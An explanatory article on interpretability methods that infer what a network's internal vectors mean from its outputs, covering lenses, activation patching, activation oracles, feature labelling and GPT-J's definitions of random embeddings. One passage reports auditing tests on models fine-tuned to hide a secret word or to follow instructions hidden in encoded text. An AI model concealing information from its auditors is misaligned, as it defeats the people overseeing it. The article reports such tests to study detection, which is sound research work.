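# Inferring what a neural network's representations mean from its outputs

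## What does it mean to infer a representation's meaning from outputs?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network is doing in terms people can understand. Networks that generate text or images compute with vectors, or ordered lists of numbers. They convert a prompt into vectors and work in that form until they produce a word or an image. Training determines what the vectors look like, and nobody records what each one means. Researchers therefore often feed a vector to a generative model, look at the resulting text or image, and conclude that the vector means, for example, "dog" or "anger".

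That conclusion can be right, but it can also depend more on the wording of the question, or on the model that answered it, than on the vector. To see how, we need to know roughly what happens between a prompt and an output.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model takes a stretch of text, such as "I hired a pet sitter to feed my" (an example from Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*), and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT* shows that for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, "One, two," becomes 3198, 11, 734, 11, where 11 is the comma.

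The model then looks up each number in a table. GPT-2's table, which Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* prints out, has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. Each row is a token embedding, the learned vector that represents one token at the model's input. Larger models have longer rows, with 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "chair". Nearly all the points in a 768-dimensional space correspond to no token. A researcher can still give the model one of these vectors, and the model will compute with it as it would with any other embedding.

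The vectors next pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things at every position in the text. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes the information at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that, leaving aside some rescaling, the vector that leaves a layer is the vector that entered it plus the contributions of the attention module and the perceptron. So the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input.

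The difference between an embedding and an activation matters when interpreting a vector. The embedding of "bark" is the same row of the embedding table whether the text is about terriers or birch trees. A few layers up, attention has mixed in information from the neighbouring words, so the activations for "bark" in the two texts can be quite different.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the activation at the last position with a vector for that token. GPT-2 reuses its embedding table for these vectors, so a token tends to score high when the final activation points in the same direction as the token's embedding. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for", after which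 "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the prompt and repeats the whole computation for the next token.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The system divides every score *z* by the temperature *T* before it computes the probabilities:

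P(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

In the textbook's four-word example, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "all" rises from 44% to 58% and "that" falls from 8% to 2%. At 2, the distribution flattens, to 35% for "all" and 15% for "that". As the temperature approaches zero, the system always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Sampling from the full distribution can produce unlikely words. A lecture from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* gives an exaggerated example in which Paris "is accordion Tuesday gravel". An odd output can therefore be due to chance, and someone who samples ten continuations and quotes the strangest learns little about the vector that produced them.

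Image generators differ mainly in their output. The most common kind, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. Vectors computed from the text prompt guide each step. Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability techniques use the next token to judge what a model is doing, so they do not apply directly to image generators. A diffusion model produces a finished picture rather than a list of word probabilities, and the picture varies with the starting noise. Somebody then has to describe the picture in words. If a vector produces a terrier on a lawn, the picture alone does not show whether the vector means "dog", "terrier", "pet" or "outdoors".

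### From an output to a meaning

Suppose a researcher runs fifty short texts about dogs and fifty about cats through a language model. She finds a vector in a middle layer that separates the two groups. Activations from the dog texts mostly point along it, and activations from the cat texts mostly don't. She then adds the vector to the model's activations while it is writing, which is called steering. The model writes a story about a dog barking at a postman, and she labels the vector "dog".

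Inferring a representation's meaning from outputs takes three steps. Someone takes a vector from a model or puts one in, this produces an output, and an interpreter, either a person or a second language model, uses the output to say what the vector means. Methods follow these same steps but vary a good deal in where the vector goes and how the interpreter reads the output.

Now suppose the vector tracks only the word "bark", which happens to occur in forty of the dog texts and two of the cat texts. Labeling the vector "dog" combines three claims: that the vector carries information about dogs, that the model uses this information, and that the vector means "dog". Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

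The vector does carry information about dogs. In the technical sense, one variable carries information about another when knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the usual measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. With fifty dog texts and fifty cat texts, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind a given text is. Checking whether the vector is active removes about half a bit. Guessing "dog" whenever it is active and "cat" otherwise gets 88 of the hundred texts right, and a researcher who saw only that score might well conclude that the vector represents the model's concept of a dog.

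But carrying information is a weak condition. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but people navigate using only the information about the streets. Interpretability researchers have the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from activations. A probe may succeed by using a pattern that the network's later layers ignore. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must check by other means, such as intervening on the network.

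To show that the model uses the information, one has to change the vector and see whether the output changes in a fitting way. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes information, which concerns the inputs that make a vector active, from use, which concerns the vector's effects downstream. If a vector becomes active in response to cats, that suggests it represents cats, and if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats, that is some further evidence. The researcher with the dog texts amplified her vector, and the output changed. But a vector that pushed the model towards the word "bark" would also fill the story with dogs, because dogs are usually what barks, so the output fits both labels.

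A claim about what the vector means is stronger still, because it implies conditions under which the vector would be wrong. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must bear information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Suppose the vector becomes active on a text about birch bark. This is a mistake if the vector means "dog", but not if it means "the word *bark* occurs". The two cases differ only in the meaning that the interpreter assigns to the same numbers.

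The birch text also suggests choosing between the labels by looking for inputs on which they disagree. A vector for "dog" should be inactive on the birch text and active on a text about a silent greyhound, while a vector for the word "bark" should do the opposite. The original hundred texts already included twelve such cases: the ten dog texts without the word and the two cat texts with it. In all twelve, the vector was active only when the word was present. The guessing rule got these same twelve texts wrong, so a researcher who read the misses as well as the score of 88 would have had good reason to doubt her label. Even a clear result would leave more than one possible label, such as "animal that barks" and "domestic dog", and philosophical theories of content differ on whether further evidence could ever reduce the possibilities to one.

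Definitions in the research literature don't always separate these claims. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a structure in activation space that is predictive of the concept and causally relevant to its presence or expression. This is a sensible working definition, and stricter than most because it requires both information and use. Yet the bark vector appears to satisfy it for the concept "dog", since it predicts texts about dogs fairly well and adding it produces text about dogs. Barez and colleagues do warn that a structure found this way may be only one of several tied to the concept, but the worry in the bark case is that "dog" is the wrong concept.

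The word "representation" adds to the confusion. Machine learning researchers, as Harding observes, often use it for any internal state of a network, while philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for states whose content helps explain what a system does. A workable compromise is to call a pattern of numbers a representation if it carries information about the input or guides the output, and to treat any claim about its meaning as separate and needing its own evidence.

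### What counts as behaviour

Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through pairs of inputs and outputs, treating the model itself as a black box. Chalmers likewise distinguishes behavioural work from mechanistic work, which examines the model's internals. Prompting a model and sampling its answers is a behavioural method.

Feeding in a vector and reading the output is a borderline case between behavioural and mechanistic methods. Copying an activation out or putting one in requires access to the network's internals, and such an intervention would count as mechanistic under the survey's definition when it supports a causal claim. But there is good reason to group it with behavioural methods, because the researcher treats the vector as another kind of input and draws her conclusion from the output, without asking how the model produced it. A probe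 fits neither category well, since it is applied to the activation and doesn't use the model's output.

Examining a network's weights or circuits clearly goes beyond examining its behaviour. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together contribute to some behaviour. In the running example, behaviour shows that dogs appear in the text when the vector goes in. A circuit analysis might show that the vector gets its value from a component that responds only to the token "bark", which would be much better evidence against the label "dog" than another fifty stories. But Barez and colleagues say that circuit discovery can require more computing power than is practical for the largest models, whereas a behavioural test only requires running the model and reading the result.

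### Where else a description can come from

When the interpreter is itself a language model, researchers call it a verbalizer, and the model it describes is the target model. The verbalizer receives a vector from the target and produces a sentence about it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a sentence contains anything that could only have come from the vector. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting. They name two other possible sources of a description, the target's input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge. A description could also come from the researcher.

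The verbalizer's answer can depend on two prompts, the text that the target model was processing when the researcher copied the activation and the question given to the verbalizer with that activation. For example, if the text was "The spaniel's bark woke the street" and the activation preserves enough of the wording, the verbalizer can recover the sentence and report that it is about a dog, as any reader could. Li and colleagues doubt that such a description is useful for interpretability, since the researcher already had the text. The question can influence the answer even more. One of their sample questions, "What is the name of the city?", presupposes that there is a city. If a verbalizer is asked which animal a text is about, it will probably name an animal, even if the activation came from a text about birches.

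The verbalizer's description also depends on what it learned in its own training. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions someone named Alice and a question about her country of origin. The answer is supposed to come from what the target model computed about Alice, but the verbalizer may have extracted only her name and filled in the country from facts it already knew. The same thing could happen less noticeably with the bark vector. A verbalizer that extracts only the word "bark" can still describe a guard dog in a yard at night, adding details that fit the word but that no one has traced to the target model. When the verbalizer and the target are copies of one model, as they often are, they store largely the same facts, so a correct answer does not reveal which of them supplied it.

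The inferred meaning also depends on the researcher's choices. She chose dogs and cats as the possible answers, and a probe with two possible answers will return one of them, whatever the vector tracks. She also picks the texts, the outputs to quote, and the name. Barez and colleagues use the label "borzoi detector" to illustrate that naming part of a network involves human choices that may be subjective. They also acknowledge that networks may use concepts that people have no word for. In that case, a list of familiar labels will still produce a best match, and nothing in the result will show that the match is poor.

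If any of these supplied the description, offering it as evidence about the vector is circular. One safeguard is to swap in a different vector while keeping the question, the verbalizer and the list of labels fixed, and to check that the description changes accordingly. This detects a leading question or a verbalizer that gives the same answer regardless of the vector. It does not rule out the input text as the source of the description, because a different text normally yields both a different vector and a different description. Separating the text from the target model requires a case where the text stays the same but the model's internal state differs, for instance two target models that process the same sentence about Alice after training that taught them different things about her.

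## How do researchers turn an internal vector into words or pictures?

Methods for describing a vector differ mainly in where the words come from. Some take them from the model's list of tokens. In others, a language model writes a sentence, or a person looks at a set of texts or pictures and says what they have in common. Each method assumes something about why the words should fit the vector, and these assumptions fail in different ways.

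### Reading the activation as a prediction

The vectors that a language model uses to score tokens against its final activation together form its output matrix. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied that matrix to activations from earlier layers of GPT-2, as though the model had stopped computing there:

logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before the output matrix W_U. The method is called the logit lens after logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The researcher sorts the tokens by score and reads the top few.

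GPT-2's early guesses on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million", and the final prediction was a comma. The actual next word is "billion". In general, the first layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and the guesses improved in later layers.

The logit lens assumes that an activation halfway through the network uses the same coordinates as one at the end. There is some reason to expect this, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives. But nostalgebraist points out that a model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the vectors at every layer. The lens would then print gibberish, even though all the information would still be there.

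The logit lens fails on some real models too. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried it on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got nothing interpretable from their example passage before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, so it would be misleading to read it as a prediction.

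Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ until the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the final output much better than the logit lens does and is less biased towards particular tokens.

However, training the correction to match the model's final output can make it print information that the activation doesn't yet contain. Suppose the prompt is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", an example from *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, and an activation in a middle layer carries "France" but nothing yet about Paris. "Paris" is still a likely final output, so a correction trained to match that output may well print "Paris". The review gives a similar explanation for the tuned lens's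 weakness, which is that it picks up what later layers will compute as well as what the activation contains now. Barez and colleagues also report evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the learned correction with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case it records how much each number in a final activation moves when someone nudges each number in a middle one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, over positions t in the text, and over that position and all later ones, t′:

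J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The top tokens are then the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For example, when a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it has already retrieved "basketball" at the token "Jordan", according to the review. A method that looks only one token ahead tends to miss this because "basketball" is an unlikely next word. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the Jacobian lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

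The readings are informative only in part of the network. Barez and colleagues put this range at roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the review, an average over ordinary text is also likely to miss some concepts and produce some false positives.

A more basic limit of all three lenses is that they can only print single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", the model has to infer that the object is a black hole. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth. That token could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee", and a reader can't tell which from the list alone.

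Their own method has the model complete such fragments into phrases, then turns each phrase into a vector and compares it with the original activation. Starting from the Jacobian lens, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time across 2,400 test sentences and five models. But the model's input includes the source sentence when it proposes phrases. Given that sentence and the correct first token, it completes the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time, so the proposals themselves are weak evidence about the activation. The evidence comes from comparing the vectors, a step that ignores the probability the model assigned to each phrase.

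### Putting the vector into another prompt

Since language models can write whole sentences, another approach is to let the model describe the vector itself. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, do this without any further training. The researcher runs the target model on a source text and copies an activation. She then writes a second prompt containing a placeholder, runs the model on it, and overwrites the placeholder's activation with the copied one. The model's continuation is the description. In symbols,

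description = f(p[h* ← h])

where f is the model, p is the second prompt, h* is the placeholder's activation and h is the copied one.

The second prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. Barez and colleagues give an example used for Patchscopes, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is in the last slot, so if an activation that carries a word is put there, the model should output that word. With a prompt for a country's largest city, an activation taken from "United Kingdom" should produce "London". However, as with Alice's country of origin, the model may have supplied "London" from its own knowledge.

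Patching shows what an activation represents only if the model processes the inserted vector as it would one it had computed at that location. The model was not trained on such insertions, and Barez and colleagues warn that they can put it in unfamiliar internal states, causing it to lose or distort some of the vector's information.

*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) shows how much the output can depend on the prompt. The researchers averaged the activations for a scientific document and inserted the result into a prompt for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the prompt asked for the specific topic of the document, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead began "The following is a scientific abstract", the continuation contained some information about the topic. If the researchers had tried only the first prompt, they might have concluded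 that the vector contained nothing about the document. Even with the best settings they found, 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

Published accuracy figures for patching may also be inflated by lenient scoring. Li and colleagues explain that the usual evaluation inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer couldn't tell which output was right. Under this rule, Patchscopes on Llama 3 named an athlete's sport in 73% of cases, averaged over fifteen source layers. With one source layer and one insertion layer, the figure was 22%. The source layers differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the lenient rule probably accounts for much of the gap.

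### Training a model to answer questions about vectors

If a model handles inserted vectors badly because it has never seen any, training it on them should help. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did this with a method they called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). They used the name LatentQA for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations.

Each training example has three parts: activations from the target model, a question about them, and the correct answer. To create an example, the researcher gives the target a prompt that should put something specific into its activations. Barez and colleagues quote a prompt that asks for "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. The matching question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer describes self-assured victory. A commercial language model wrote the prompts and the question-answer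 pairs. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the correct answer when it receives the activations and the question.

In this procedure, the researcher takes the right answer from the prompt, assuming that the activations carry what the prompt asked for. But the activations may no longer carry it, or the target model may not have followed the instruction. In either case, the verbalizer learns to give an answer that its input doesn't support.

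*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone the assistant has. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a movie review is positive. For the third kind, the verbalizer received activations from up to twenty consecutive tokens and had to predict up to twenty tokens just before or after them. This last task needs no human labels, so the supply of examples is almost unlimited. It also rewards the verbalizer for recovering the target's input text, which can make a description correct even if it doesn't describe the target's own processing.

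An activation oracle receives the vectors at placeholder tokens, but it adds them to the existing activations where LIT overwrites them:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the vector under study, and ‖·‖ is length. The formula keeps the direction of v and gives it the length of h. Karvonen and colleagues chose this so that vectors from different sources would have a consistent scale. But the oracle never receives the original length of v, so it can't distinguish a short vector from a long one that points in the same direction.

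Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that concealed information. In one test, other researchers had fine-tuned, or further trained, copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions hidden in encoded text, and the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or exceeded every earlier method. For each secret-keeping test, the researchers wrote two questions, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and reported its result, so a single untested question would probably score somewhat lower.

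These are real successes on hard tasks, since the secret word appears nowhere in the text given to the target. But at 21% accuracy, about four in five answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express doubt.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA data. They think activations often do not contain the answers to its questions, so training on them encourages guessing and vague replies. To replace the data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracles' score on a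 new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles still frequently hallucinated, making specific claims about the model's reasoning that nothing supported.

Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time in one set-up. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. This method filters out errors that vary from one draw to the next, but not errors the oracle makes every time. For example, oracles built on Qwen tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the question. One was right exactly half the time on a test for flattery, although the relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well.

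Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders. In this method, one model, the verbalizer, describes a vector in words and is trained so that a second model can rebuild the vector from the description.

### Labelling a vector from the texts that activate it

In another family of methods, researchers look at when a part of the network becomes active rather than asking the model for a description. The simplest part to study is a neuron, a unit that produces a single number. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead.

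An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder first rewrites an activation h as a much longer list of numbers, f, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Training makes the rebuilt vector ĥ as close as it can to the activation h while keeping most of the list at zero. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own vector, so h is approximately a sum of a few feature vectors at different strengths. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one understandable thing, but training doesn't name the features.

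To find a name, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They then score the label. In the method that Bills and colleagues published in 2023, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a language model sees only the label and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between prediction and reality:

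score = (1/n) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where a_i is the real activity on item i, c_i is the predicted activity, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations.

Other researchers have used simpler scores, and the choice matters more than one might expect. Consider again the vector that tracks the word "bark". It was active on 42 of a hundred texts, of which forty were about dogs and two about cats. Three labels for it score as follows:

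| Label | Share of active texts that fit the label | Share of fitting texts on which the vector is active | Texts in both groups, as a share of texts in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 42 of 42 (1.00) | 42 of 100 (0.42) | 42 of 100 (0.42) |
| "dog" | 40 of 42 (0.95) | 40 of 50 (0.80) | 40 of 52 (0.77) |
| "the word *bark*" | 42 of 42 (1.00) | 42 of 42 (1.00) | 42 of 42 (1.00) |

Researchers often check a label by showing people the examples that activate the vector most and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only the first column. By that standard, "animal" is a perfect label for the bark vector and beats "dog", because raters never see the texts about silent animals. The second column would instead give a perfect score to a label that is too narrow, such as "barking spaniels". Only the last column penalises both labels that are too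 broad and labels that are too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took a correct set of labels and randomly deleted half of them, which makes a concept too narrow, or added extra ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five passed, including correlation and the measure in the last column of the table. The 2023 formula is one of the five when researchers compute it on representative text, but it failed on the mixture of top-activating and random passages that Bills and colleagues used.

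Later work has kept the automated labelling but varied the check. In one alternative, a model writes new texts that fit the label, and researchers test whether the feature becomes active on them. This catches labels that suit only the original passages. In the bark example, some of the new texts about dogs would not contain the word, and the feature would stay inactive on those. But this check covers only how the feature responds to input, so even a perfect score doesn't show what the feature does to the output.

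### Labelling a vector from what it changes

Output-based labels fill that gap. The researcher adds the vector v to an activation h at some strength α and compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the addition:

Δ(w) = log P(w | h + αv) − log P(w | h)

She uses the tokens w with the largest increases as the label. She can also let the model write at length in both conditions and ask a person or a language model to describe the difference. With the bark vector, either method would probably point to dogs.

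This approach assumes that adding a large amount of a vector artificially has the same kind of effect as the amounts that occur naturally, which is questionable in practice. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with the Activation Difference Lens, which subtracts an original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy and amplifies the difference while a model writes. A language-model agent receives the resulting text, together with readings from Patchscopes, and guesses what the fine-tuning taught. Tuning the strength of the amplification took about a hundred runs, and the procedure worked best when the output was close to incoherent.

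In their comparison, both the oracles and this procedure scored about 2 out of 5, which was enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. So amplification can uncover something true. But when the model is close to breaking down, the interpretation of its text depends heavily on the agent reading it, and a strength chosen because it worked well on known cases may be wrong for a new vector.

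With image generators, researchers make the same kind of intervention and look at the picture. The simplest example is a generative adversarial network, an older design than the diffusion model. It turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The researcher picks a direction d and generates G(z), G(z + d), G(z + 2d) and so on. If the face grows older from one picture to the next, she calls the direction "age". This method is called latent traversal, after the usual name for the generator's internal space, "latent space". In a diffusion model, she can add d to the vectors computed from the prompt or to an activation inside the network. She has to use the same starting noise for every picture, or the pictures will differ for reasons unrelated to d.

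Researchers can name a direction in a generator's internal vector space after finding it or before. Some first find the directions along which the vectors vary most, then look at how each one changes the pictures. Others start with labelled pictures, such as faces with and without glasses, and compute a direction that separates them. Either way, the name depends on what a viewer notices. If older people in the training photographs wore glasses more often, one direction might add both wrinkles and glasses, and a viewer expecting age could easily treat the glasses as a detail. Starting from many different faces, including ones that already wear glasses, would help to separate the two.

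### One vector, three readings

Different methods can give very different readings of the same vector, as an example from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes an alternative to sparse autoencoders that builds its dictionary from activations copied out of real texts. Entry 50 comes from a headline that begins with the word "How" and is about the television series *Luther*. Because the entry is also an activation, a researcher can project it onto the vocabulary, patch it into a prompt, or label it from the texts that activate it. Only the third reading is a published result. The other two are expectations based on how the methods work.

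According to the published label, the entry responds specifically to the token "How". The strongest examples are three forum questions, about a programming error, a trigonometric identity and a piece of web software, all with an activation value of exactly 4.331. The values probably match because each question begins "Q:How". A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its input up to "How" is the same for all three. The three questions therefore amount to one example, and weaker examples, such as "How do we promote your campaign?" at 3.211, are better evidence that the word itself is responsible.

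The logit lens would probably print likely next words, such as "to", "many" and "much". Someone who saw only that list might call the vector "quantity" or "instructions". In a model that behaved like BLOOM, the list might instead start with "How".

Patching the activation into different prompts would give different answers. The repetition prompt with "cat" and "hello" should return "How". A prompt about the text's topic might produce a claim that the text is empty or an invented how-to question, because the activation contains little information about the topic. The answer should not mention a television detective, because the model had not reached that part of the headline when it computed the activation. If a description did mention one, that detail must have come from somewhere else.

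"How" and "to" can both be right, since one names the word that produced the vector and the other a word that the vector makes likely. The researcher's conclusion therefore depends partly on which method she picked, and each method limits the possible answers before anyone looks at the vector:

| Method | What it takes in | What it can answer in | Who chose that vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses | One activation | Single tokens | The designers of the model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens |
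| SelfIE and Patchscopes | One activation and a prompt | Any text the model can write, within the form the prompt invites | The researcher who wrote the prompt |
| LatentQA and activation oracles | One or more activations and a question | Free text, in the style of the training answers | The people and models that wrote the training questions and answers |
| Labels from inputs | The activity of a neuron or feature across many texts | Short phrases that summarise those texts | Whoever selected the texts, and the person or model that named the pattern |
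| Labels from outputs | A vector and a strength | Tokens, or phrases that describe a change in the writing | The tokenizer's designers, or the person or model that described the change |
| Latent traversal in images | A direction and a starting picture | Names for visible changes | The viewer, or the annotators whose labels defined the direction |

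## What did GPT-J's definitions of vectors that are not words show?

Patching normally inserts an activation that a model computed from text. In 2023 Matthew Watkins instead inserted random points from the embedding space of GPT-J, an open language model that EleutherAI released in 2021. He asked the model to define them as though they were words. A few kinds of definition kept coming back, mostly about people who do or don't belong to a group, but also about holes or small round objects.

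The definitions could have come from the prompt, from GPT-J's general tendencies, or from the way Watkins sorted the answers, but not from a source text, because these vectors had none. Watkins and his readers tested some of these possibilities in public over the following months.

### From "hatred" to random points

The experiments in *Mapping the semantic void* (Watkins 2023, writing as mwatkins) began with spelling. Watkins had found 26 directions in GPT-J's embedding space, one for each letter, that could be used to predict a token's first letter with 98% accuracy. Subtracting enough of the right direction from a word's embedding made GPT-J give the wrong first letter. To test whether the altered vector kept the word's meaning, he asked GPT-J to define it. After a small subtraction, GPT-J still defined "hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike. As he subtracted more, the definition became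 "a feeling of hatred", and then a person outside a particular group. Moving an embedding in a random direction caused the same loss of meaning.

GPT-J's definition of a vector seemed to depend on the vector's distance from the centroid, which is the average of all the token embeddings. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most of them lie at a distance of about 1 from the centroid, which is itself 1.718 from the origin. Watkins sampled 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid and put each one into the prompt "A typical definition of '...' is", followed by an opening quotation mark. That makes 11,200 definitions, although Watkins gives the number as 6,000 elsewhere in the post.

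At the centroid, GPT-J's answer was "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of 0.5 from it, most answers were about people who are members of groups. Near 1, where the real tokens lie, groups were still the most common topic, but some definitions were about authority, states of being or the ability to do something. Farther out, definitions about royalty, religious orders and holes appeared, with animals from about 1.2 and plants from about 2.4. Definitions about small things became common and then rare again between roughly 2 and 200, often in combinations such as "a small round hole". The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10. Beyond about 500, nearly all were about people in a group with something in common.

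Watkins wrote that this looked like a primitive ontology, a basic scheme of the kinds of things that exist, arranged in layers around the centroid. The many groups and non-members reminded him of set theory, and the near-absence of modern technology made him think of a pre-modern worldview or a small child's picture book. He called these observations naive and said he had no idea what the pattern meant.

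Some of the apparent order in the definitions came from how Watkins sorted them. He read all the outputs, then listed keywords for the themes he had noticed. When a reader asked how both "group membership" and "group non-membership" could fill their charts at small distances, he explained that the first category counted any definition containing "member", so it included all the definitions about non-members. The charts show how often certain words occurred at each distance, but someone else might have chosen different themes.

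The wording of the prompt had an even clearer influence. In an appendix to *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins repeated the experiment at 18 distances with two other wordings. With the prompt "According to the dictionary, '...' means", about 90% of the answers at a distance of 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'". With the Oxford English Dictionary in the prompt, 95% were "'to be' or 'to have'". The vectors at this distance are almost identical to the centroid, so the wording must be why GPT-J defined them as "to be" here and as a person outside a group with the original prompt.

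Farther out, the three prompts gave similar answers, and Watkins reasonably took this as a sign that the pattern didn't depend on one phrase. But all three prompts ask for a dictionary definition. One reader suggested making the vector a character in a very short story and seeing what the character did. That would have been a better test, but nobody in the thread reported trying it.

### What the geometry explains

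Several readers thought the layers came from the mathematics of high-dimensional space, where random points lie in a narrow band of distances from any reference point. Watkins had described the tokens as lying where two hollow spheres intersect, one centred on the origin with a radius of about 2 and one centred on the centroid with a radius of about 1. The researcher leogao showed that a single random cloud with no special structure looks the same. He drew 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions and shifted them all by 3 in every coordinate. The points then lay about 100 from the origin and about 32 from their own centre.

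GPT-J's numbers fit this account. A displacement of length 1 at right angles to a centroid of length 1.718 gives a vector of length √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99, which is the radius of the larger sphere. Watkins accepted the correction but later pointed out that it changes only his description of where the tokens are, not the pattern in the definitions. Another commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, noted that a centroid so far from the origin would be surprising for purely random vectors, so training may have pushed all the tokens in a common direction.

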